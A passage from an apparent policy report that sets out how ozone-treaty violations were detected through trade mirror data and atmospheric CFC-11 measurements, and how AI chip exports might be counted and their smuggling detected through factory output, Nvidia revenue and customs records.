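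After countries report their trade, someone has to compare the figures. In May 2026 the Secretariat sent exporters' figures for 2024 to the 161 countries that exporters had named as destinations. It also offered importers' figures to the 71 countries that importers had named as suppliers, but only 25 had asked to see them. No rule requires a government to explain a difference it finds. *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024), an essay on strengthening the treaty, lists third-party verification of importers and exporters among the measures that a 2023 workshop identified.

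Another remedy is to check with the importing country before goods are shipped. In 2005 the parties urged developed countries to get written confirmation from the importing government before exporting CFCs for developing countries' basic needs. Companies in the EU tried this but often got no reply, so they settled on asking twice and then shipping if no answer came. The United States decided not to try. The informal prior informed consent system (iPIC), which UNEP put online in 2006, makes these checks easier. Officials share lists of their licensed traders on a secure site, and an officer in the exporting country can ask a counterpart whether the importing country will accept a particular shipment.

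UNEP OzonAction, which runs iPIC, counted 112 member countries plus the European Union in October 2025. China and India are members, but the United States is not on the list. In 2023 and 2024, members sent more than 5,800 queries covering about 250,000 tonnes and recorded refusals for 1,895 tonnes, less than 1 per cent. Reasons for refusal included exhausted quotas, mismatched company names and forged licences.

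UNEP was not told the outcome of queries covering 42 per cent of the tonnage, so the true refusal rate could be a good deal higher. The low rate also does not show that illegal trade is rare. Honest exporters' shipments go through iPIC, and a careless forger's may too, but officials have no reason to send a query about CFCs labelled as an uncontrolled substance.

### The gap of 2019

The Secretariat's recent totals include one gap that dwarfs those of the 1990s:

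| Year | Reported imports (tonnes) | Reported exports (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 191,089 | 198,316 |
| 2018 | 264,675 | 197,686 |
| 2019 | 429,575 | 238,935 |
| 2020 | 477,686 | 562,754 |
| 2021 | 537,246 | 649,549 |
| 2024 | 607,251 | 642,927 |

In 2019, reported world imports exceeded reported exports by 190,000 tonnes. A year later, reported exports more than doubled. Real trade does not follow this pattern, so the reporting must have changed.

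The Secretariat offers no explanation, but the likely cause is HFCs. The Kigali Amendment came into force on 1 January 2019, and each country has to report HFCs from the year the amendment takes effect there. A UNEP fact sheet by Ezra Clark gives the example of a country that ratified on 25 September 2019. The amendment took effect there on 24 December, so the country had to report its HFC trade for 2019. If the country supplying its HFCs had not yet ratified, that country did not have to report the matching exports.

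China, the largest producer of HFCs, accepted the amendment only in 2021. Reported exports probably jumped in 2020 because that was the first of the three baseline years for which most developing countries must supply HFC data, even if they ratify later. The gap has since reversed, with reported exports exceeding reported imports by 112,000 tonnes in 2021 and 36,000 in 2024. This would also happen if some importers had not yet joined the amendment.

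If this is right, cheating did not cause the largest mismatch in the recent record. The totals would have misled anyone using them to look for illegal HFC trade in those years, first in one direction and then in the other.

### HFCs entering the European Union

The best-documented attempt to catch HFC smugglers with mirror data is the European Union's, and the people involved still disagree about the result. The EU's F-gas Regulation limits the amount of HFCs that companies may put on the market. Supply under the quota fell by 37 per cent in 2018. Prices rose to four to six times their pre-quota level, which made smuggling worthwhile.

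There were three sets of figures to compare: the reports companies file under the regulation, the EU's customs statistics, and Chinese export data that European chemical companies had bought from commercial sources in China.

In *Criminal trade in climate-harming HFC refrigerants flourishes in EU*, EIA first used European figures to estimate that companies had illegally put HFCs equivalent to up to 16.3 million tonnes of CO2 on the EU market in 2018, more than 16 per cent of the quota. It added production and imports, subtracted exports and exemptions, and compared the result with the quota. It had to estimate several of these items because company reports for 2018 were not yet out.

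The European Commission's *Indications of illegal HFC trade based on an analysis of data* (2019) responded to EIA's estimate using companies' reports, which the Commission had by then. The reports showed 100.2 million tonnes on the market, where EIA had estimated 117.4 million. EIA had put EU production at 49.6 million tonnes when it was 35.3 million, and had left out some smaller items. With the corrected figures, the total no longer exceeded the quota.

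The Commission also found that imports in the company reports (111 million tonnes in 2018) closely matched those in the customs statistics (109 million). It concluded that importers who declared HFCs at customs were mostly reporting them properly, and that illegal trade must consist mainly of gas that customs never saw. This reasoning is sound, but the same importers supply both sets of figures, so the match doesn't show how much gas was smuggled.

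Only the Chinese data could help with that, because they were recorded at the other end of the journey. In 2016 and 2018 they showed far more HFCs leaving China for the EU than the EU recorded arriving, but in 2017 there was no gap. The Commission thought this odd, because prices had barely risen in 2016, so there was little reason to smuggle, and the incentive in 2017 was at least as strong.

The Commission had other doubts about the Chinese figures. Nobody could say how the sellers had collected them. Recorded exports to individual countries swung sharply from year to year, and landlocked Austria barely appeared, which suggests that exporters were recording the port of arrival rather than the customer's country. Names like R134a and R143a are also easy to confuse, and a tonne of R143a warms the climate about three times as much as a tonne of R134a, so a small mix-up can cause a large error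 when tonnes are converted to CO2 equivalent. The Commission accepted that smuggling was happening but said that these data could not show how much.

EFCTC (2020), an association of European fluorocarbon producers, reported that Chinese exports to the EU in 2018 were 27 per cent higher than the imports in EU customs statistics, a gap of 19 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The gap is close to EIA's figure of 16.3 million, but only by coincidence, since the two measure different things. EFCTC's members lose sales to smuggled gas, so they had an interest in a high figure. EFCTC's own consultant, Oxera, said more cautiously that illegal trade "could be one of the reasons" for the difference.

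EFCTC later recalculated its 2018 figure because of what the trade publication Cooling Post reported as "a data integrity issue". It then said that smugglers could have brought in up to 73 million tonnes in 2018 and 2019 combined. That total also includes a suspected route through neighbouring countries, whose imports from China had grown faster than their markets seemed to need.

Taking the Chinese data at face value, the Commission singled out Ukraine's rapid import growth as the main concern among the neighbouring countries and thought Turkey's growth of about 10 per cent a year plausible. EIA then sent investigators. Its *Illegal refrigerant gases imported into the EU inside products* reports that they identified Romania as the key entry point, with gas coming mainly from Turkey and Ukraine. The trade figures had therefore raised concern about only one of the two main sources.

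EIA now puts illegal trade in bulk HFCs at 20 to 30 per cent of legal trade, but concedes that nobody can determine its exact size. According to EIA's *More Chilling Than Ever*, some smugglers now disguise HFCs as hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), newer refrigerants that face lighter regulation. If they apply the false label in the exporting country, the shipment is missing from both countries' HFC figures, so comparing the figures reveals no discrepancy.

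## How air measurements exposed unreported CFC-11

The best-known case of cheating under the Montreal Protocol did not appear in the reports that governments sent to the Ozone Secretariat. From about 2013, somebody was making thousands of tonnes a year of CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam. The treaty had ended production for such uses everywhere by 2010, and governments had reported almost none since 2006. Scientists discovered the new production by measuring the gas in the air at remote stations, without help from the country that proved to be the source of most of the located emissions.

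### From concentrations to emissions

Almost nothing destroys CFC-11 near the ground. The gas spreads around the world, drifts up to the stratosphere and breaks apart there in strong ultraviolet light. About 2 per cent of it breaks down each year, according to the Associated Press (2018), so its average lifetime in the air is about 50 years. Winds mix CFC-11 through the atmosphere much faster than sunlight destroys it, so a dozen well-placed stations are enough to estimate the total amount in the air.

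That total changes only when somebody emits more gas or sunlight destroys some, which gives a simple balance:

Emissions in a year = change in the amount in the air + (amount in the air ÷ lifetime)

The last term is the amount destroyed. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used a lifetime of 57.5 years. They found that the concentration fell by 2.1 parts per trillion (ppt) a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 ppt a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017. One ppt of CFC-11 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 24,300 tonnes, so a rough version of their calculation looks like this:

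| | 2002–2012 | Mid-2015 to mid-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Average concentration (ppt) | 247 | about 230 |
| Amount in the air (tonnes) | 6.0 million | 5.6 million |
| Destroyed each year (tonnes) | 104,000 | 97,000 |
| Yearly fall in the amount (tonnes) | 51,000 | 24,000 |
| Emissions each year (tonnes) | 53,000 | 73,000 |

The team's own models, which treat the two hemispheres and the stratosphere separately, gave emissions of 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 ± 3,000 for 2014 to 2016. The table's last column covers a slightly later period.

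CFC-11's atmospheric lifetime is uncertain, with a likely range of 43 to 67 years. With a lifetime of 52 years, the emissions in the table would be 64,000 and 83,000 tonnes. But the increase between the two periods would change by less than 1,000 tonnes, because an error in the lifetime shifts both figures by nearly the same amount. The method is therefore much better at measuring changes in emissions than their absolute level.

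### A decline that slowed

Montzka and colleagues work mainly at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Staff at 12 remote sites filled pairs of flasks about once a week, when the wind brought clean air, and sent them to a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. Automatic instruments at six sites also tested the air several times a day. All three of NOAA's measurement systems showed that the decline in CFC-11 was slowing.

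The concentration of CFC-11 fell at a steady rate for ten years after 2002, and then the rate of decline halved. Scientists had projected that it would fall 1.5 to 2 times faster after 2002. Once production stops, the only large source is the "bank", the gas still inside old foam and cooling equipment, which was about 1.4 million tonnes in 2008. As the bank shrinks, it leaks less each year. Montzka and colleagues calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or about 25 per cent.

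Changes in atmospheric circulation could have caused part of this. If air rises into the stratosphere more slowly, sunlight destroys less CFC-11, and emissions calculated from the balance equation come out too high. The team ran three-dimensional models with the recorded winds of those years and concluded that the true increase might be as little as half their estimate.

Two other observations were hard to explain without new emissions. Most industry is in the Northern Hemisphere, so new emissions make CFC-11 more concentrated there than in the south, and that difference grew by 50 per cent. From 2013, high autumn readings of CFC-11 at Mauna Loa in Hawaii also began to coincide with high readings of HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, two industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts.

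Leaks from old foam were an unlikely source. The foam would have had to release its CFC-11 at twice the rate of 15 years earlier. If the demolition of old buildings were the cause, emissions should have risen first in rich countries, but US emissions were falling. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

The paper appeared in May 2018, more than five years after the rise began. Montzka had already discussed the uneven decline at scientific meetings in 2016, but weather could have caused a single slow year, and the team needed several years of data to rule that out.

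### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Remote stations sample air that has already mixed, so they are good for measuring the world total but poor for finding a source. To find a source, scientists need a station close enough to catch its plume before it disperses. Two such stations were downwind of China's industrial east, one at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and the other on the Japanese island of Hateruma.

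*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used the records from both stations. *How we traced 'mystery emissions' of CFCs back to eastern China*, written by some of the team for Dialogue Earth, explains the method. CFC-11 readings spiked when polluted air passed a station, and the spikes had grown since 2013. The scientists used weather data to simulate how plumes travel, then worked out which emissions, and from where, would produce the measured spikes.

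Air measurements showed that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, more than doubling its emissions. The increase came mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in emissions.

Nobody has located the source of the rest of the rise in CFC-11 emissions. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) gives the global rise as 13,000 ± 7,000 tonnes a year and eastern China's share as 7,000 ± 4,000. The central estimates leave about 6,000 tonnes a year untraced, but the uncertainties are wide enough that the untraced part could be very small, or larger than the part scientists traced. NOAA blames gaps in the world's observation network for the failure to locate it.

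The tracing also depended on luck. The scientists wrote in Dialogue Earth that the puzzle would have gone unsolved if the main sources had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south in China, or in India, Russia, South America or most of Africa.

### The foam makers and the hidden factories

The air data could not show who was using the gas. EIA investigated foam makers, and its *Blowing It* (2018) presented evidence from 18 companies in 10 provinces that foam makers were using it. Executives at these companies described the practice as common throughout the industry. EIA later had a laboratory test foam samples from companies it had investigated, and the tests confirmed CFC-11, according to EIA's *Montreal Protocol must adapt fast to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs*.

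Firms seem to have used CFC-11 to save money. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) reports EIA's explanation that China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012 and began phasing out HCFC-141b, the usual substitute for CFC-11, in 2013. HCFC prices rose, and some firms secretly went back to CFC-11. EIA put China's resulting emissions at between 10,307 and 12,165 tonnes a year, inside the range Montzka and colleagues had published. EIA already knew that range, so the match is weaker evidence for its estimate than an independent one would be.

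China's delegation called the report's accusations baseless at a treaty meeting in July 2018. The government was already checking the 19 firms that EIA had named. According to an embassy letter from later that summer, described in EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, the checks had found no CFCs at 12 of the firms and CFC-11 at one, with six cases still open.

In *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (UNEP, 2019), the Chinese government describes what it did next. Inspectors visited 1,172 companies between August and October 2018, tested products from 394 of them, and fined six a total of 1.4 million yuan. In a second campaign in 2019, they visited 656 companies, and samples from 37 needed laboratory retests.

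Officials also found three hidden production sites. One, in Liaoning, was behind a seafood processing workshop and held 145 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. The other two were in idle factory buildings in Henan. Together the three sites held about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11, equal to roughly two days of eastern China's extra emissions. They also held enough raw material to make perhaps 220 tonnes more.

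The University of Bristol, whose scientists helped with the tracing, says the amounts China reported were very small compared with what the air data implied. Inspectors can seize only what is on site that day, and producers had time to shut down after the first paper came out. Even so, inspectors with full legal powers accounted for very little of the unreported CFC-11 that instruments on two foreign islands had measured.

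According to Yang, China's regulators missed the CFC-11 because they were watching a different part of the industry. They imposed quotas on around 50 registered producers and inspected them often, but the foam sector consists of many small firms. Foam makers bought the CFC-11 already mixed into a liquid ingredient, which officials would have had to test to find it, and nobody expected a phased-out gas to come back. At the November 2018 Meeting of the Parties, China admitted that its monitoring system was "extremely weak".

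The government then required factories that produce carbon tetrachloride as a by-product to install meters, and sent supervisors to all 16. Ten HCFC-22 producers set up a hotline offering rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for tips. In 2024 China raised its penalties. The parties never formally found China responsible.

### The fall by 2019

According to NOAA's summary, two studies published together in February 2021 showed that emissions had dropped. Montzka led the global study, which combined NOAA's data with data from an independent network. Sunyoung Park led the other, which again used the Korean and Japanese stations.

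| Emissions of CFC-11 (tonnes a year) | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
| 2014–2017 (world: to 2018) | 70,000 ± 10,000 | 15,000 ± 4,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

The global emissions figures have large uncertainties, mostly because CFC-11's atmospheric lifetime is uncertain. That affects every row alike, so the fall in global emissions is better established, at 17,000 ± 7,000 tonnes a year. Eastern China accounts for 60 ± 30 per cent of the fall.

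Publicity and the Chinese crackdown probably explain much of the fall, but some of the decline in eastern China's production may have come before the first paper. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, which factories tend to release when they make CFC-11, suggest that production there was already declining during 2017 and 2018. Global emissions were still high in 2018, when eastern China's had begun to drop, which is another sign of sources elsewhere.

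Emissions in 2019 may still have been 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes higher than they would have been without the illegal production. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how fast emissions would otherwise have fallen.

### HFC-23 and the feedstock chemicals

The same method has since revealed a larger discrepancy for another gas, HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22. Over a century, HFC-23 warms the climate 14,800 times as much as the same weight of CO2. Its lifetime is about 222 years, so the air loses less than half a per cent of it each year, and nearly everything that factories release shows up as an increase in its concentration.

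The treaty's scientific and technical advisers compared such estimates with the parties' reports in 2024. According to IISD, an institute that covers environmental negotiations, they found that 75 to 89 per cent of estimated HFC-23 emissions were missing from the reports. Unreported emissions from China made up about 20 to 50 per cent of the gap, so at least half of it came from elsewhere. After some of the most heated talks at that year's meeting, the parties asked "relevant" countries to monitor HFC-23 "as appropriate".

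Air measurements also bear on the feedstock exemption, which cannot be enforced through annual reports alone. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* (Bourguet and Lickley, 2024) modelled three other CFCs whose emissions had not fallen as reported production implied, and attributed about 90 per cent of CFC-113 emissions to its use as a feedstock for the refrigerant HFC-134a. Much of this feedstock leakage may be legal, but Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research warning that feedstock emissions and space debris could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

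*CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region emitted 7,600 ± 1,700 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year, based on about 12,000 air samples from two sites there. These emissions do not prove that anyone is making CFC-11 again, because chemical plants may still use carbon tetrachloride as a feedstock and can leak it.

### What the air cannot show

Air measurements can expose large undeclared production without the producer's consent, and forged documents don't affect them, so they are more independent than most treaty checks. However, they can miss cheating on a smaller scale. Measurement error alone makes a single year's global estimate uncertain by 1,500 to 3,000 tonnes, so a factory releasing 1,000 tonnes a year, more than 20 times the amount Chinese officials seized, could go unnoticed.

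The instruments also measure only the CFC-11 that escapes, which may be much less than factories make. Foam traps most of the CFC-11 that goes into it and releases it over decades. NOAA's summary estimates that the illegal production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the world's bank of stored CFC-11. The range is wide because nobody knows how much leaked during manufacture. The instruments would not detect a stockpile in sealed tanks until someone used it.

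A station also cannot identify who is responsible for emissions. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that the 2019 study could not tell which industry was responsible; investigators on the ground had to identify it.

New stations would help most in the regions that scientists cannot yet monitor. Yang reports that the parties approved $400,000 in 2024, but only to assess whether possible sites are suitable. China planned its own network, with measurements from 2022, although a government's own stations are a weaker check on that government. Monitoring elsewhere may be declining. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a World Meteorological Organization warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing. The next full review of the science, NOAA's *Scientific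 Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, is due at the end of December 2026.

### Heat and power from AI chips

For AI chips, the closest equivalent to escaped gas is heat. A server turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, and one with eight Nvidia H200s uses up to about 10 kilowatts. The largest AI sites use hundreds of megawatts and need substations and long rows of cooling units. These are visible in satellite images, which outside analysts already use to estimate how much computing a site can hold. A country would struggle to build a giant data centre in secret, and other countries can look for one without its permission.

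Smuggled chips are much harder to see. A hundred servers use about a megawatt, roughly as much as a large office building. The Landsat satellites' thermal sensors can distinguish patches about 100 metres across, and a megawatt spread over one patch is 100 watts per square metre, about a tenth of the strength of midday sunshine. About 570 chips would bring a data centre under the November rule on remote access. At the same rate per chip, they would use about 0.7 megawatts, and the heat would not show who was renting them.

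Closer observation works better. Malaysian authorities have searched for illegal bitcoin mines with heat-sensing drones, and an electricity company can spot an unexplained megawatt of demand on its own network. But a drone needs permission to fly, and the electricity records belong to a local company. Both methods could help a government that wants to find smuggled chips, but they would be of little use against one that doesn't, which is where the air measurements proved so valuable.

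Heat is also weaker evidence than CFC-11 because it does not identify its source. After 2010, permitted production of CFC-11 was almost nil and no other gas has the same chemical signature, so any CFC-11 that the old bank could not account for pointed to a breach. Heat from a smuggled H200 cannot be distinguished from heat from one that Nvidia sold under licence, a Chinese-made chip or a bitcoin miner.

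Analysts could try a balance like the one for CFC-11, by estimating the number of AI chips in a country and subtracting those it made or bought lawfully. Suppose they estimated that a country's AI servers use 2,000 megawatts, with an error of 20 per cent either way. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, that is 1.6 million chips, give or take 320,000. Even if they knew the lawful supply exactly, 100,000 smuggled chips would be too few to detect with that margin of error.

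Such an estimate would be more useful under an agreement that capped each country's total computing power, because analysts outside a country could then detect an excess of several hundred thousand chips. With or without a cap, they would first need a reliable count of the chips the factories had made.

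## Counting AI chips at the factory

CFC-11 can be made in a small workshop, but advanced AI chips require factories that cost tens of billions of dollars and that only a few companies know how to run. Most of those companies are publicly traded and must publish accounts. This makes chips easier to count at the source than most goods, but the count becomes less accurate with each sale after they leave the factory.

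### From design to server

A handful of firms design nearly all AI chips, and Nvidia is by far the largest. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, adds up different models by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do as many 8-bit operations per second. By a rough sum of Epoch's figures, Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations made up more than half of the about 20 million H100-equivalents that all designers had sold by the end of 2025. Google, Amazon and AMD are the other big American designers, and Huawei leads in China.

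Most chip designers send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. The foundry prints the circuits on silicon discs called wafers, which are then cut into dies. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity, according to industry analysts cited by Epoch AI, which treats the figure as uncertain by five percentage points either way.

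Memory makers stack memory dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data to the processor fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. Micron sold nearly $2 billion of HBM in the quarter to August 2025, about a fifth of the total market as estimated by Epoch.

TSMC then mounts the processor dies and the memory stacks side by side on another piece of silicon, a process it calls CoWoS. Nearly all high-end AI chips go through this step, usually six to ten weeks before they ship. Server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE then install the finished chips, often eight to a server.

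AI chips are easiest to count accurately at the packaging stage, when each chip first exists as a single object, one company handles nearly all of them, and none have been resold. Wafers are a poor unit because the same production lines also make processors for phones and laptops. High-bandwidth memory is a better unit because it goes mostly into AI chips, but the amount per chip varies by model and the price ranges from $10 to $20 a gigabyte, so sales figures give only a rough chip count. Server assembly involves too many companies.

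TSMC must know how many chips it packages, and each designer must know how many it receives, so an inspector with access to both sets of records could compare the two counts. Outsiders have to estimate, because TSMC doesn't publish its packaging output. Industry reports put its capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a month at the end of 2025. If capacity grew steadily during 2025, TSMC could have packaged 600,000 to 690,000 wafers that year.

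The range for wafers is fairly narrow, but the number of chips depends on their size. At 15 chips per wafer, about right for Nvidia's large Blackwell packages, the ceiling for the year would be 9 to 10 million chips. A wafer holds nearly twice as many of the smaller H100s. To find out which models TSMC was packaging, analysts have to look at what the designers sold.

### An estimate from Nvidia's revenue

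Epoch AI uses Nvidia's revenue to estimate how many chips it has sold. Nvidia reports its revenue from computing hardware every quarter, and its executives say roughly how much came from each generation of chip. Epoch divides each generation's revenue by an estimated price taken from press reports and analysts.

Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, which ran from February 2024 to January 2025. Subtracting about 3 per cent for software and cloud services leaves $99 billion. Blackwell chips brought in $11 billion, and the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, brought in about 13 per cent of the total. The rest came almost entirely from the H100 and H200.

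| Chip | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips sold (millions) | Range (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75 billion | $25,000–32,000 | 2.66 | 2.34–3.00 |
| H20 | $13 billion | $10,000–15,000 | 1.07 | 0.87–1.30 |
| Blackwell | $11 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 0.30 | 0.26–0.33 |
| Total | $99 billion | | 4.03 | 3.47–4.63 |

Nvidia therefore sold about 4 million AI chips that year, give or take 15 per cent. The range assumes that every price is wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely, but it leaves out other errors. For example, some revenue comes from complete servers, which cost more per chip than the chips alone. Epoch's ranges are wider, running from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it for most chips and quarters.

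Nvidia's shipment figures provide one good test of the method. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, disclosed that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is 8 per cent too high for Hopper and 15 per cent too low for Blackwell. The combined totals differ by only 2 per cent. Epoch may be crediting some Blackwell revenue to Hopper.

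Nvidia supplied both the revenue and the shipment totals, so the match supports Epoch's arithmetic but does not independently verify Nvidia's figures. There is some protection against false figures, because Nvidia would have to deceive its auditors and shareholders to hide a large number of sales. But its accounts are made for investors and do not show where any chip went.

Epoch's estimate for Amazon's Trainium chips was much less accurate than its estimates based on sellers' accounts. Amazon does not report Trainium revenue separately, so Epoch mainly used satellite images and company statements to work out how many chips two large data centres held, then scaled up. In January 2026 it estimated that Amazon had installed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon said the number was a little over 1.4 million. The estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure, outside Epoch's usual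 margin of error.

Google's chips fall somewhere in between. Google designs its tensor processing units (TPUs) and buys them through Broadcom, which publishes its AI revenue. Epoch estimates Google's share of that revenue, then estimates the price of each chip from the cost of its parts and Broadcom's likely profit margin. For the newest model in its data, Epoch's estimate is about $12,000 a chip, while one research firm had estimated $8,000. At the lower price, the same revenue would imply 50% more chips.

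Revenue also excludes chips that a company has made but not yet sold. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, valued at production cost rather than selling price. According to a Reuters report cited by Epoch, its inventory included about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably meant for China. A treaty would have to count those chips if it limited production, but not if it limited sales.

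### How much computing power is installed

Epoch estimates that the designers it tracks sold more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, about half of everything they had sold by the end of that year. It thinks the designers it leaves out, such as Microsoft and Meta, account for less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The total covers delivered chips, whether or not they have been switched on. Epoch does not subtract retired chips, but this matters little for now because the chips are so new.

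Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that installed computing power grew 2.6-fold over a year. If that pace held throughout 2026, the world would end the year with about 50 million H100-equivalents. You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter, 65 per cent more than in the second.

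Epoch has also begun to estimate where the chips go. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025.

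These totals are accurate enough to show how fast the stock is growing and who holds most of it, but too rough to reveal smuggling by subtraction. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025. That is about 3 per cent of the world total, well within the total's margin of error.

### Where the count is lost

Sales to the big cloud companies are the simplest to track, because these companies buy in bulk and mostly keep what they buy. Nvidia soon knows little about where the rest of its chips are. A 2023 estimate put complete Nvidia-built servers at only a fifth of its data centre revenue, which means other companies assembled most of the machines and found the customers for them.

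Some builders sell directly to users and others go through distributors. Avellar and Grunewald name TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics as large ones. Distributors rarely deal with the final customer. They sell to a great many resellers, most of them small and scattered around the world. A chip can therefore change hands four times before anyone uses it, and each company knows only its own supplier and customer.

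Avellar and Grunewald would have auditors trace a random sample of chips from the factory to the final building, since nobody could follow the paperwork for every chip. The main aim would be to confirm that American companies are not selling directly to forbidden customers. They still rate the method's effectiveness as low.

A manufacturer may not know where its products end up. After a server made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte was found in Shanghai with banned Nvidia chips, a spokesman said the company had shipped it to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026). Gigabyte's records may be accurate, but a count based on them would not show that the server left Malaysia.

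Chips can sometimes be counted again after delivery. Epoch's smuggling report cites press findings on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so might be in a warehouse, in transit or in China, and Epoch allows that none may have been diverted. The mismatch was visible only because Megaspeed was large enough for reporters to add up its purchases and for Nvidia to check its sites.

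By contrast, estimates of who owns the chips further down the supply chain are mostly guesswork. Epoch AI (2026) assigns every TPU to Google and every Huawei chip to Chinese customers as a group, and uses 2024 estimates to divide up AMD's sales. These assumptions are reasonable for a study of who has the most computing power, but they wouldn't help an inspector find out which firm in Johor had bought a particular rack.

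### What customs data add

Every chip that crosses a border should appear in some country's customs records, which don't depend on Nvidia. Sellers' own geographic figures are a poor substitute because they often show where customers are billed rather than where chips are shipped. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, Nvidia attributed 18 per cent of its revenue to customers billed in Singapore, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 per cent, because many buyers only handle their invoices there.

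Customs records classify goods under headings too broad to single out AI chips. Complete AI servers share heading 8471 of the international tariff system with ordinary laptops, and AI processors on cards usually come under 8473, which covers computer parts in general. According to TrendForce (2025), Nvidia uses the narrower codes 8471.50 and 8473.30, but Taiwan's trade agency published figures only for the broad headings. Even the narrower codes include other computers and components.

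Analysts look for changes in trade figures that ordinary computers can't explain. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia were worth $3.4 million in March 2023, $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Demand for ordinary computers would not have grown that much, so the increase almost certainly consisted of AI servers. The figures don't show how many of them stayed in Malaysia's new data centres.

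The US government has better records than the public, because officials at BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can see exporters' filings. But the filings cover only goods leaving the United States, so they leave out a server that a Taiwanese company builds with Taiwanese-made chips and ships directly to Malaysia.

All of this assumes that the shipper described the cargo truthfully. In June 2026, Malaysian officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers with AI chips, which the paperwork described as computer components (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October, the authorities announced that they had stopped another shipment, worth $12.2 million and labelled "electric components" (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Both shipments were bound for another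 Asian country. Had they got through, the first might have appeared in the statistics as ordinary parts, and the second might not have appeared under a computer heading at all.

In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compares mirror data as ozone officials do, checking China's records of servers arriving from Malaysia against Malaysia's records of servers leaving for China. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion and Malaysia only $0.6 billion. At $35,000 to $49,000 per chip, roughly what Nvidia chips cost as part of a complete server, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for 65,000 to 91,000 chips.

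The gap runs in the opposite direction to the one smuggled refrigerants tend to leave, but it still fits smuggling well. A chip smuggler has little to fear from Chinese customs, since China does not enforce American export law, but has good reason to mislead Malaysia, which introduced permits for re-exporting American AI chips in 2025.

Some of the difference may still have an innocent explanation, since transit trade can distort these records, as it does refrigerant records, and not every server contains AI chips. Juniewicz claims only that the data are consistent with smuggling. The comparison also misses cargo that was mislabelled or shipped through a third country.

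Commercial trade records are more detailed, sometimes including the chip's name, but cover far less. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of trade and procurement records for AI chips. It counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents, and says its total almost certainly understates how many were diverted.

### TSMC's chips for Huawei

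The count at the factory can also fail even when the number of chips is right. American rules bar TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC die inside a Huawei AI processor. TSMC cut off Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

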